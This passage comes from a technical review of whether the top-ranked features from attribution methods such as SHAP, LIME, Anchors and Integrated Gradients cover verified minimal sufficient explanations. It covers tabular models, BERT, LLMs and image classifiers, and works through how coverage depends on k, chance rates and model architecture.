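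Anchors selects its own number of features, and many of its explanations failed because they had too few. On German, they averaged 2.2 features, while the smallest explanations averaged 6.3 and never had fewer than three. On Lending, the averages were 1.3 and 1.4, and Anchors nearly always succeeded. LIME's sets were the same size as a minimal explanation, so its failures came from selecting the wrong features.

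A tiny model from the same paper shows how a ranking can leave out features that a guarantee needs. The model classifies animals by asking one question per class and picking the class with the highest score. These are its scores, with the ones for a pit viper in the last column:

| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no | Pit viper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 | −0.0547 |
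| Bird | Feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | Six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | Fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 | −0.0550 |
| Mammal | Milk? | 0.3615 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 | 0.0290 |

Anchors explained the label "reptile" by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad in the dataset also has none of these, but the model classifies it as an amphibian because it has no tail. The solver found a minimal explanation with six features: a tail, a backbone, no legs, no feathers, no milk and no fins. Venom isn't included because, with these six fixed, the reptile score is at least −0.0445 and every other class scores below −0.05, whether or not the animal is venomous.

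Integrated Gradients or SHAP, applied to the reptile score, would attribute the whole score to venom, since the other six answers affect only the other classes' scores. The top-1 set {venomous} does not guarantee the prediction, and all other features tie at zero, including ones the model never uses. A user could avoid this by explaining the probability of "reptile" instead, because it also depends on the other classes' scores.

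### SHAP and background knowledge

The solver in these tests allowed every combination of feature values, including impossible ones such as an unmarried husband. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, measured how much these impossible combinations affect the results, and included SHAP in their tests. They used 62 versions of 24 public datasets and three kinds of models, which were decision lists (ordered if-then rules), boosted trees, and small binarized neural networks (whose weights and activations take only two values).

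To exclude impossible inputs, they extracted rules that hold without exception in the training data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". A set then counts as sufficient if the prediction holds for every input that obeys the rules. To turn the scores from SHAP and LIME into sets, they kept every feature whose score had the sign that supports the prediction. These are the average shares of explanations that were sufficient:

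| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks | Decision lists, with rules | Boosted trees, with rules | Binarized networks, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 49.5% | 72.9% | 58.9% | 91.7% | 93.8% | 95.0% |
| LIME | 6.1% | 38.3% | 8.2% | 31.1% | 60.6% | 47.9% |
| Anchors | 24.0% | 13.9% | 6.6% | 73.9% | 73.0% | 70.1% |

SHAP's sets contained some minimal explanation in about half to three quarters of cases without the rules, and in over 90% with them. These are the most favourable verified results for SHAP and the closest to a coverage measurement. But they don't apply to a short top-k set, because here SHAP could select any number of features with the right sign. Yu and colleagues report that the vast majority of the sufficient sets from all three methods were not minimal and much larger than necessary. They show this only in scatter plots, so the exact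 share and the typical size are unknown. A random set of the same size would also pass sometimes, and the paper doesn't report how often.

The rules raise the rates partly by shortening the explanations. On the 65-feature version of Adult, the average size of the smallest explanations fell from 7.5 features to 3.0 for binarized networks, from 7.5 to 3.7 for decision lists, and from 5.0 to 2.8 for boosted trees. A top-ranked set that missed one of seven necessary features may well contain all three that remain necessary with the rules.

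Rules linking the inputs can also create minimal explanations that a ranking would never find. In an example from the paper, a classifier outputs 1 if at least two of three binary inputs are 1, and the actual input is (1, 1, 0). Without rules, the only minimal explanation is {1, 2}. Suppose instead that inputs 1 and 2 are always 1 when input 3 is 0. Knowing that input 3 is 0 then guarantees the output, so {3} is a minimal explanation, as are {1} and {2}. If SHAP treats the inputs as independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the scores are 1/3, 1/3 and −1/6. The set of supporting features is {1, 2}, which Yu and colleagues would count as correct, although it shares no input with {3}.

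The rates with rules may also be too high. Each rule held for about 99% of unseen data on average, but a dataset produced about 2,000 rules, so a realistic input could easily break at least one. The verifier would then ignore that input even if it were a real counterexample. The rates without rules are too low because the verifier also counts unrealistic inputs as counterexamples, so the fair figure probably lies in between.

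In this experiment, the exact verification method was faster than SHAP on every type of model except boosted trees. For binarized networks, it took an average of 0.2 seconds per explanation, compared with 183 seconds for SHAP. For boosted trees, it took 80 milliseconds, compared with 6 for SHAP. The models were small enough for a solver to handle easily, so the results provide little evidence about language models.

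### Linear models and the right ranking

For linear models, one way of ranking features always puts those of a smallest explanation at the top. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* for every classifier that adds up one contribution per feature and compares the total with a threshold. This includes naive Bayes classifiers, which treat features as independent within each class and add up the evidence from each one.

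The method calculates how much each feature could cost the predicted class:

δᵢ = (feature i's current contribution) − (the lowest contribution it could make)

A set of features is sufficient if the δ values of the features outside it add up to less than the lead over the threshold. To find a smallest explanation, we rank the features by δ and take them from the top until this condition holds. No other set of the same size leaves a smaller δ total outside it, so if the top k features are insufficient, so is every other set of k features.

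In the paper's example, a classifier predicts whether a radio listener is young or older from whether they like each of four stations. One listener likes stations 1 and 3 but not 2 and 4, and the classifier predicts "young" with a lead of 2.56. Each station's δ value is the most that changing its answer could reduce this lead, and the values are 6.43, 5.90, 0.00 and 2.49. If only station 1 is fixed, changing the others could reduce the lead by 8.39, which is enough to change the prediction. If stations 1 and 2 are fixed, the other two could reduce it by only 2.49, so {1, 2} is a smallest explanation.

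For a linear model's total, attribution methods use nearly the same formula. They also start from each feature's current contribution, but Integrated Gradients subtracts the feature's contribution at the baseline, and SHAP with independent features subtracts its average contribution. If the baseline sets every feature to its worst value, Integrated Gradients gives exactly the δ values. If each feature has two equally likely values, ranking by signed SHAP scores also gives the right order, although features with δ = 0 get negative scores instead of zero.

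With other data, SHAP can get the order wrong. Suppose a classifier adds 3 points if input 1 is 1, 2 points if input 2 is 1, and 1 point for each of inputs 3, 4 and 5 that is 1. It outputs "positive" if the total is at least 3. When all five inputs are 1, {1} is the smallest explanation. If each input is 1 half of the time, SHAP's scores for the total are 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so input 1 ranks first. But if input 1 is 1 in 90% of the data, its score falls to 0.3 and it ranks last. Input 1 still guarantees a positive output on its own, but its SHAP score is low because its value is so common.

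Marques-Silva and colleagues also compared SHAP with minimal explanations directly. Their algorithm can list all the minimal explanations of a prediction, and across 37 datasets it found an average of about 29,000 per input, with a limit of one million. For Adult and Spambase, a spam email dataset, they counted how many of SHAP's five highest-ranked features were among the five that occur in the most minimal explanations. They report that SHAP mostly did well, although in some cases there was no overlap. They give the percentages only in a chart.

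This overlap can't be converted into coverage, because a set of five features can't contain an explanation that needs ten, however well the two lists match. Frequency can also be a poor guide to importance. In the five-input classifier, the minimal explanations are {1}, {2, 3}, {2, 4}, {2, 5} and {3, 4, 5}. Input 2 appears in three of them and input 1 in only one, because input 1 is sufficient on its own. A method that correctly ranked input 1 first would miss the most common feature, while one that ranked input 2 first would match it even though {2} isn't sufficient.

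### SHAP compared with corrected scores

The corrected version of SHAP described in the previous section credits a feature only when adding it makes a set sufficient. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) built a tool that estimates these corrected scores and compared its rankings with SHAP's. The tool adds features in many random orders and records which feature makes the set sufficient in each. To keep this fast, it tests sufficiency on the inputs SHAP had already sampled instead of analysing the model. A set counts as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the explained input on those features gets the same prediction.

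The comparison covers ten tabular datasets with 50 inputs each, and 20 handwritten digits from MNIST. The models include logistic regression, decision trees and a convolutional network. The paper measures agreement with rank-biased overlap. For each depth d from 1 to 5, it takes the share of features that the two top-d sets have in common, and weights these shares by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. The last column of the table below shows the average score that two random rankings would get.

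| Dataset | Features | SHAP, signed | SHAP, absolute | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Mux6 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Corral | 6 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Adult | 14 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Connect-4 | 42 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| SPECTF | 44 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Spambase | 57 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| COIL 2000 | 85 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Clean1 | 166 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
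| DNA | 180 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Agreement between the two sets of scores is well above chance on most of the tabular datasets, so Marques-Silva and colleagues go too far in concluding that there is "essentially no correlation". They also find it surprising that the overlap never reaches 1, but it can't, because the five weights add up to only 31/32. Two identical rankings would score 0.97, or 0.94 on Iris, which has four features. The highest values they report for Mux6 and Iris match these maximums, which suggests that SHAP matched the corrected ranking perfectly for at least one input in each. The average agreement on the larger datasets is still poor.

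The results for Mux6 and Corral are the most trustworthy. Both have six binary features, so there are only 64 possible inputs. SHAP sampled almost all of them, which made the sufficiency test nearly exact. On MNIST, the test used about 2,900 samples out of an enormous number of possible images. An insufficient set of pixels could pass because no sample contradicted it, so the lack of agreement on MNIST might be partly due to the corrected scores.

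Rank-biased overlap depends heavily on feature order, which coverage ignores. If SHAP swaps the first two features and ranks the rest correctly, the overlap drops from 0.97 to 0.47, but the top-2 set stays the same. Conversely, two rankings can agree on the first five features and still differ on the rest of a ten-feature explanation.

Even the corrected ranking doesn't guarantee coverage. Suppose a model outputs 1 if inputs 1 and 2 are both 1, or if inputs 3 and 4 are both 1. When all four are 1, the minimal explanations are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and all four inputs get the same corrected score. The top-2 set depends on how the tie is broken and could be {1, 3}, which isn't sufficient. A method could therefore match the corrected scores exactly and still produce a top-2 set that contains no minimal explanation.

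### Masking tests on language models

For language models, the nearest measurements come from masking tests. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) gives the usual formula for the sufficiency of the top k tokens:

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(text with only the top k tokens unmasked)

Here p is the model's confidence in the label it gave to the full text, and a lower result is better. The formula measures lost confidence, not whether the prediction changes. With two labels, a drop from 0.99 to 0.60 gives a poor score of 0.39 but leaves the label the same, while a drop from 0.55 to 0.45 gives a much better score of 0.10 but flips the label. An average score is therefore not enough to work out what share of texts keep their label after masking, let alone how often top-ranked sets contain a verified explanation.

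These scores are more useful for comparing methods. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) notes that researchers use sufficiency to rank attribution methods, but that high and low values have no clear meaning by themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes randomly chosen tokens as a baseline in its masking tests. It applies Shapley values and Integrated Gradients to BERT on SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and FEVER, where it checks claims against evidence. If a top-k set beats random tokens, the ranking contains some information, but the set can still lack a token that the guarantee requires.

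Aghababaei and colleagues found that Gradient SHAP and DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's activations with those at a baseline, did consistently worse than Integrated Gradients in masking tests on their four text datasets. Gradient SHAP took about a tenth of the time. The masking results would favour Integrated Gradients if methods with better masking scores reliably covered more verified explanations, but nobody has tested whether they do.

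Researchers have also searched for sufficient sets of tokens directly, which gives some idea of how large a top-k set might need to be. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) trained BERT to produce such a set along with each prediction, a method they call sufficient subset training. The model gives every token a number between 0 and 1, and the tokens that reach 0.5 form the set. It then processes the text again with the other tokens altered. Training rewards the model for predicting the correct label, for keeping its prediction on the altered text, and for choosing few tokens.

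They trained one version with masks in place of the other tokens and one with random words. They compared both versions with Anchors and SIS, which they applied to ordinary BERT models. The tests used SNLI and IMDB film reviews. Sizes are average shares of the text, and the other columns show how often the prediction stayed the same.

| Method | IMDB: size | IMDB: masks | IMDB: random words | SNLI: size | SNLI: masks | SNLI: random words |
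|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1.1% | 39.6% | 89.1% | 10% | 40.2% | 35.2% |
| Anchors, sampling similar words | 1.2% | 23.4% | 89.1% | 18% | 33.9% | 28.6% |
| SIS | 22.6% | 97.9% | 89.0% | 12.7% | 49.3% | 44.8% |
| Subset training with masks | 29.0% | 98.1% | not reported | 39% | 95.9% | not reported |
| Subset training with random words | 49.7% | not reported | 95.7% | 53.7% | not reported | 95.4% |

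This comparison doesn't include Integrated Gradients or SHAP, and no verifier checked the sets, so the percentages are not coverage rates. They also depend strongly on how the sets are tested. On IMDB, Anchors kept about 1% of the tokens and preserved the prediction 89% of the time when random words replaced the rest, but only 40% when masks did. Perhaps random words seldom change the label of a long review. If so, almost any set would pass that test, but the comparison has no empty or random set that could confirm this.

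In the same experiment on MNIST, the results differed even more between tests. Anchors' sets preserved the prediction for 97.5% of images under an attack that searches for harmful changes of up to 0.12 per pixel, 91.1% with random pixel values, and 16.1% with zeros. The attack is the closest of the three tests to robust sufficiency, but its failure to find a harmful change doesn't prove that none exists. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues found a verified rate of only 25% for Anchors on MNIST, with changes of at most 1% per pixel. The two experiments used different networks, which may explain part of the difference.

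The 29% of a review found by subset training may not be the minimum BERT needs, because subset training doesn't look for minimal sets and it changes the model being explained. If BERT did need 29%, the top 20% of tokens could never be enough. On MNIST, when Bassan and colleagues put almost no weight on choosing few inputs, the sets settled at 50% of the image, which they attribute to the 0.5 threshold and the random starting values. The sets trained with random words contain 49.7% and 53.7% of the text, so their size may also come partly from the training setup.

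SIS explains an ordinary BERT model, so its 22.6% is a better guide for users of Integrated Gradients or SHAP. That figure is probably still too high for many reviews, because Anchors passed the masking test on about four reviews in ten with sets that averaged about 1% of the tokens. A guarantee against all word replacements would be harder to meet and could require many more tokens.

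## Why coverage depends on the fraction of inputs selected

A top-k set can miss a minimal explanation because the ranking is poor or because k is too small. The explanations VeriX found for handwritten digits averaged 23% of the pixels, so the top 20% could not contain an explanation of that size even if the ranking were perfect. A larger k makes full coverage easier, but it does so for a random set too.

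### The lowest-ranked member

Suppose a text has 20 tokens, and the three in its minimal explanation rank 1st, 2nd and 14th. Every top-k set from k = 2 to k = 13 contains only two of the three, so full coverage requires k to be at least 14. This minimum depends only on the rank of the lowest-ranked token in the explanation.

A set of k tokens cannot contain an explanation longer than k tokens, so the number of tokens selected limits the coverage rate. For example, if 40% of the texts have explanations longer than k tokens, no method that selects k tokens can have a coverage rate above 60%.

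For a fixed ranking, raising k adds tokens without removing any, so a text that has full coverage keeps it. The coverage rate therefore never falls as k grows, and it reaches 100% when every token is selected.

Masking tests don't follow this rule, as the beer review in the first section showed. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) found the same with a handwritten "9". As they masked more of its pixels, the network's confidence fell below their threshold of 0.7, then rose back to 0.704. A curve of masking results can therefore go down as k grows, even if the coverage curve for the same ranking doesn't.

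### Coverage by chance

There are C(n, k) ways to choose k tokens from a text of n. A set that contains all m members of a given explanation has k − m places left, to fill from the other n − m tokens. The probability that a random set has full coverage is therefore

C(n − m, k − m) / C(n, k)

If a text has 20 tokens and the explanation has 3, only 17 of the 4,845 possible sets of 4 tokens contain the whole explanation, or about 0.4%. The table gives the probability for other sizes.

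| k out of 20 | 1-token explanation | 3-token explanation | 5-token explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (10%) | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (20%) | 20% | 0.4% | 0 |
| 6 (30%) | 30% | 1.8% | 0.04% |
| 10 (50%) | 50% | 10.5% | 1.6% |
| 16 (80%) | 80% | 49% | 28% |

For 3-token explanations, a coverage rate of 50% would be far above chance at k = 4 but no better than guessing at k = 16, so readers need the chance rate to interpret a study's result.

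The chance rate depends on the number of tokens as well as the percentages. If the text has 200 tokens and the explanation has 30, the explanation is still 15% of the text, but a random half of the tokens has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of containing all of it. The chance rate also depends on how explanation sizes vary between texts. Suppose half of a set of 20-token texts have 1-token explanations and half have 5-token ones. At k = 10, the chance rates are 50% and 1.6%, which average about 26%, whereas applying the formula to the average size of 3 gives 10.5%. A study should therefore calculate the chance rate for each text and then take the average.

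Coverage by chance is also more likely if any minimal explanation counts. The ten-token toy review has two minimal explanations, {not, good} and {boring}. A random set of four tokens contains {not, good} 13% of the time, but contains at least one of the two explanations 50% of the time.

### Surplus tokens

When a top-k set has full coverage, k − m of its tokens are surplus. They don't affect the guarantee, but they make the set less useful. Someone who sees 16 of 20 words highlighted can't tell which three make up the explanation.

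One method might cover 3-token explanations in 60% of texts at k = 16, while another covers them in 30% of texts at k = 4. The first method's rate is higher but only 11 percentage points above chance, and it requires 13 surplus tokens. The second method's rate is about 85 times chance, with one surplus token. A person checking whether a model ignored some sensitive word might still prefer the first method, because missing a token would be a more serious error than including a few extra ones.

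The simplest way to report this trade-off is to give the rank of the explanation's lowest-ranked token for each text. Readers can then calculate the coverage rate and the surplus for any k. For an m-token explanation in an n-token text, a random ordering gives an average rank of m(n + 1)/(m + 1), which is 15.75 when m = 3 and n = 20. A method that averaged 6 on such texts would do much better than chance but would still need three surplus tokens on average.

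### How small misses compound

If a top-k set includes each of five needed tokens with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it includes all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. That probability falls to 35% for ten needed tokens and 4% for thirty. To cover 90% of five-token explanations, a method would have to find each token about 98% of the time.

Real misses are unlikely to be independent. If they all occur in the same difficult texts, a method with a 10% miss rate misses all five tokens in 10% of texts and none in the rest, so the coverage rate is 90%. If no text has more than one miss, half of the texts have a miss and the coverage rate is 50%. The average recall is 0.9 in both cases, so readers can't work out the coverage rate from a study that reports only recall. The range of possible rates is wide, and it gets wider as explanations get longer.

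### How much of the text a ranking needs

Some researchers have fixed the test and measured how large k must be to pass it. Carter and colleagues did this for a recurrent network (an older design that reads a text word by word) that predicts how a beer reviewer rated the aroma. They used their own search method, SIS, which also appeared in the earlier comparisons. SIS masks the words of a review one at a time, always choosing the word whose removal lowers the output least. Once every word is masked, it restores them in reverse order until the output passes a threshold for a strongly positive rating. It does the same for strongly negative ratings, but with increases and decreases in the output swapped.

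For comparison, they also restored words in the order given by attribution scores, highest first:

| Order | Median share of the review needed | Largest share needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIS | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| Effect of masking each word alone | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| LIME | 7.2% | 84.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.7% | 89.7% |

With Integrated Gradients, half of the reviews needed no more than 7.7% of their words, but at least one needed almost 90%, so no single fraction suits every review. When Carter and colleagues limited the attribution methods to the number of words SIS had used, the selected words often fell far short of the threshold.

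Part of the difference may come from how the scores were combined. Each word's rank depended on the sum of the absolute values in its vector of Integrated Gradients scores. This sum ignores sign, so restoring a highly ranked word can push the output the wrong way. The experiment was also only a masking test, in which an average embedding replaced the missing words.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, instead fixed the number of tokens selected and tested whether a better set of the same size existed. They kept 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens, hid the rest from BERT, and averaged the change in its confidence over the four levels. On SNLI, confidence fell by 43.8 percentage points with the top-ranked tokens from Integrated Gradients and by 20.0 with those from LIME. It rose by 1.5 points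 with a search that tried random sets and kept the best one, and by 1.7 with the best method, which improves sets by swapping tokens.

So on these texts k was usually large enough to preserve the model's confidence, and the problem was the ranking. But the random search does not measure the chance rate, because it could run the model up to 1,000 times for each explanation. A typical SNLI pair has about 24 tokens and therefore only 276 possible sets of two, so the search could try nearly all of them. It also chose its sets using the same measure that scored them, which Integrated Gradients does not optimize.

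Small sets may also look better than they are because BERT seldom sees such heavily masked text in training. When Hase and colleagues trained the model on masked inputs as well, the random search lost 15.4 points on SNLI instead of gaining 1.5. Integrated Gradients lost less than before, 32.9 points, so the gap between the two methods shrank from 45 points to about 18. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* reports that distortion from masking correlates strongly with the share of the input removed. Masking tests are therefore least reliable when k is small, which is the case that most interests users.

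Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the steps can take the place of tokens in the same kind of test. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, removed steps from mathematical solutions one by one. They accepted a removal if the model still gave the correct answer in at least four of five samples and the shortened solution remained a fairly likely text for the model to write. They tried three orders of removal on five models and two datasets:

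| Order of removal | Share of steps left |
|---|---|
| Least influential first, by gradients | 18.0–30.8% |
| Random | 21.8–33.4% |
| Least important first, as judged by another language model | 31.4–42.5% |

Removing steps in gradient order left fewer steps than removing them in random order in nine of ten comparisons, by 1.7 to 4.0 points. With the model Olmo 3 on the dataset HARP, random order left fewer, by 2.2 points. These differences are small, so most of the shortening came from checking each removal. A user who takes the top 20% of an attribution ranking makes no such check. These shares also exclude steps that already state the answer and everything written after the model had enough to answer, and a different search might find smaller sets.

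### Choosing k for each text

Texts differ in how many tokens they need, so k could vary by text. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, select the tokens that score higher than both neighbours and above the text's average. For DistilBERT on sentence pairs averaging 21 tokens, this gave an average k of 4.5 for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients. People who marked the important words chose about 4.

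Kamp and colleagues studied how well methods agree with one another and with people. Chance affects agreement too, because any two methods agree completely when k equals the number of tokens in the sentence. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) makes this point and warns that a small k can leave out important tokens. The peak rule slightly raised the agreement of Integrated Gradients with other methods compared with a fixed k of 1 to 4, but did not raise it compared with a fixed k of 5.

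The peak rule has a serious flaw for coverage because it can never select two neighbouring tokens. Each would have to score higher than the other. In the toy review, "not" scores 0.25 and "good", right after it, scores 0.10. Both are above the average of about 0.09, but the rule selects only "not". However accurate the scores were, it would leave {not, good} uncovered, along with phrases such as "very good" or "never boring". Kamp and colleagues skip neighbours on purpose because they regard them as part of the same signal, which makes sense for a display that only has to point a reader to a phrase.

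The number of tokens a guarantee requires depends partly on the changes a verifier allows, so no rule based only on the attribution scores can determine it.

### Comparing with random sets at several values of k

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) includes the comparison with chance in its measure. It keeps the top k tokens, removes or replaces the others, and calculates how much of the model's original score remains. It then does the same with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the top-k set beats, so a random ranking would get 50%.

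They ranked tokens by attention weights and by gradients in seven language models on four English datasets. With the top 20% of tokens and the rest deleted, the win rate was below 50% in 18 of the 56 combinations. They also varied k for two of the models on French and German texts. These are some of the win rates:

| Model and language | Ranking | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
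| GPT-2, German | Attention | 47.2 | 52.7 | 57.0 | 61.7 | 66.6 |
| GPT-2, German | Gradient | 54.5 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 47.1 | 42.0 |
| LFM2, French | Attention | 76.6 | 64.0 | 66.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| LFM2, French | Gradient | 60.2 | 66.9 | 71.8 | 75.3 | 78.1 |

For GPT-2 on German, gradients do better at 10% and attention does better from 20% upwards. For LFM2 on French, the better method changes twice as k increases. A study that tested only one value of k could have found either method better, depending on the value chosen.

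A win rate can fall as k grows, even though coverage can't, because the random sets grow too. Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. For attention in GPT-2 on French texts with 20% of inputs selected, the paper gives a win rate of 15.8% in its main results and 49.0% in the test of different k, so the exact figures aren't very reliable.

Basu and Chakraborty tested Integrated Gradients only on BERT. Its top 20% was not significantly better than random sets for any text in the five datasets. This is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because with 100 random sets per text, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. After their correction for testing 500 texts at once, either at least 50 texts count as significant or none do. Integrated Gradients could therefore have beaten every random set on 40 texts and still scored 0%.

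### Keeping the same number of words

Some tests use the attribution scores directly instead of cutting the ranking off at k. Soft-NS, for example, takes scores between 0 and 1. It keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, blanks out the embeddings of the rest, and measures how close the model's output stays to the original. If a method gives higher scores overall, Soft-NS keeps more words, so the method can look better without ranking the words any better.

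Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, measured this effect for the language model Llama on IMDb film reviews. Integrated Gradients kept an average of 18 words and got a Soft-NS of 0.089. Random scores kept 80 words and got 0.132, so by this measure they explained the model better.

Their correction raises every score to the same power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π and each method keeps the same expected share of words. Suppose one method gives four words the scores 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09, and another gives them 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The rankings are identical, but the first method keeps 1.64 words on average and the second 2.4. If the target is 0.6, α is 1/2 for the first method, which makes its scores equal to the second's. The correction never changes the order of the words. Huang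 and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

After the correction, Integrated Gradients did better than random scores. Its average over five datasets was 0.504 against 0.427 for one language model, and 0.458 against 0.365 for the other. But on SST-2 with Llama, most methods beat random scores only when the model kept about half of the words or more. When it kept the 10% to 30% of words that people usually highlight, those methods preserved the output no better than random scores did.

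Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the model needs more context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order. The test may also contribute, because it keeps words at random. Even with a perfect ranking, the chance of dropping a needed word grows with the number of words needed. If a prediction needs five words and each has a score of 0.9, the test drops at least one of them 41% of the time. Selecting the top five words from the same ranking would keep all of them every time. The corrected measure compares the methods more fairly, but a poor result at a low target doesn't mean that the top-ranked words fail to cover an explanation.

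### Long prompts

A fixed k becomes a smaller fraction as the input grows, and the number of tokens that could wrongly rank near the top grows too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid a sentence giving a made-up password in a long, irrelevant text and asked a language model for the password. They then measured what share of the total attribution score went to the relevant parts of the prompt, which they defined as the instructions, the password sentence and the question. These are the results for LLaMA-2-7B:

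| Method | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.50% | 3.75% | 2.50% | 1.88% |
| Size of the gradient | 11.49% | 8.21% | 4.44% | 2.28% |
| TokenSHAP, a Shapley-value method | 17.73% | 14.82% | 9.91% | 5.24% |

At 4,000 tokens, about 95% of the TokenSHAP score and 98% of the gradient score went to irrelevant text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the methods break down on long prompts. Their alternative, which learns how much extra attention to each token would make the answer more likely, put 41.75% of its score on the relevant parts at 1,000 tokens and 18.83% at 4,000.

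However, a method can rank every relevant token first and still give those tokens a small share of the total score. The equal-score row implies that about 75 of the 4,000 tokens were relevant. If each of those scored 3 and every other token scored 1, the relevant tokens would fill the top 75 places but get only 5.4% of the total. TokenSHAP's share may have declined mostly because relevant tokens made up a smaller fraction of the longer inputs. Its average score for a relevant token was about 2.7 times that for an irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens, and 2.9 times at 4,000. For the gradient, the same ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.2, so it did get worse at separating relevant tokens from irrelevant ones.

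Dilution still matters if k is a fixed number. Suppose 1% of the irrelevant tokens outrank the lowest-ranked member of a 5-token explanation. In a 1,000-token prompt, that is about 10 irrelevant tokens, so k has to be about 15 to include the whole explanation. In a 4,000-token prompt, k has to be about 45. The required k triples, but as a share of the prompt it only changes from 1.5% to about 1.1%. A fixed percentage therefore works better than a fixed number as prompts get longer, though it selects more surplus tokens.

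Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that depends only on rank. They deleted the lowest-ranked tokens from long question-answering prompts and measured how often the model still answered correctly. For Qwen3-14B, the accuracy was as follows:

| Share of tokens kept | Equal scores | Size of the gradient | Their attention method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59.0% | 80.5% | 82.3% |
| 50% | 45.5% | 79.6% | 81.7% |
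| 10% | 3.6% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| 5% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 51.2% |
| 3% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 15.6% |

With only 10% of the tokens left, the gradient ranking did far better than equal scores, even though it had looked close to useless on long prompts in the other test. Deleting half of the tokens caused almost no loss in accuracy, but accuracy fell by about half when only 10% remained and collapsed at 5%. The test counts correct answers after deletion, so it doesn't verify that the remaining tokens guarantee the model's answer. It also doesn't include Integrated Gradients or TokenSHAP.

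## Why coverage depends on the architecture of the model

Two models can give a text the same label and still need different values of k. One model's minimal explanation may contain more tokens, so even a perfect ranking would need a larger k for that model. An attribution method may also rank tokens well for one kind of network and badly for another.

If two models give the same label to every allowed input, they have the same minimal explanations, even if they compute those labels differently. Their exact Shapley values for the label are also the same if the models agree on the masked texts that the calculation uses, but their Integrated Gradients scores can still differ.

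### Joint and alternative reliance

Suppose three toy classifiers look for the words "boring", "dull" and "tedious". They differ only in how many of these words a review must contain before they label it negative. All of them label a review negative if it contains all three words. The words are interchangeable, so for such a review each has a Shapley value of 1/3 in all three models.

| Words required | Minimal explanations | Smallest k that covers one of them |
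|---|---|---|
| one | three, with one word each | 1 |
| two | three, with two words each | 2 |
| all three | one, with three words | 3 |

The classifier that requires one word accepts any of the three, so the words are alternatives, while the other classifier needs all three together. The attribution scores are correct and identical in both cases, but the top-1 set guarantees the label only for the classifier that requires one word. As in the 21-input example from the first section, alternatives make it easier to cover at least one explanation, but not any particular one.

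### Explanation size in image models

In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) used a masking test to look for this difference in 13 image classifiers. They divided each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 patches, blurred most of them, and searched for small sets of visible patches that kept the predicted class at 90% or more of its original probability. A set counted as minimal if no smaller set inside it also reached 90%. The search followed only the five most promising candidates at each step, so it could miss some sets.

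Jiang and colleagues then removed patches from each minimal set one at a time and counted the smaller sets that still kept at least half of the original probability. Many such sets suggest that the model adds up evidence from many patches, so losing one lowers its confidence only slightly. They call this behaviour compositional. They call a model disjunctive if it needs few patches but can use any of several combinations.

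| Model | Type | Minimal sets per image | Patches per set | Smaller sets with half the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | convolutional, older training | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 | convolutional, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | convolutional, newer design | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
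| DeiT-S, distilled | transformer that imitates a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

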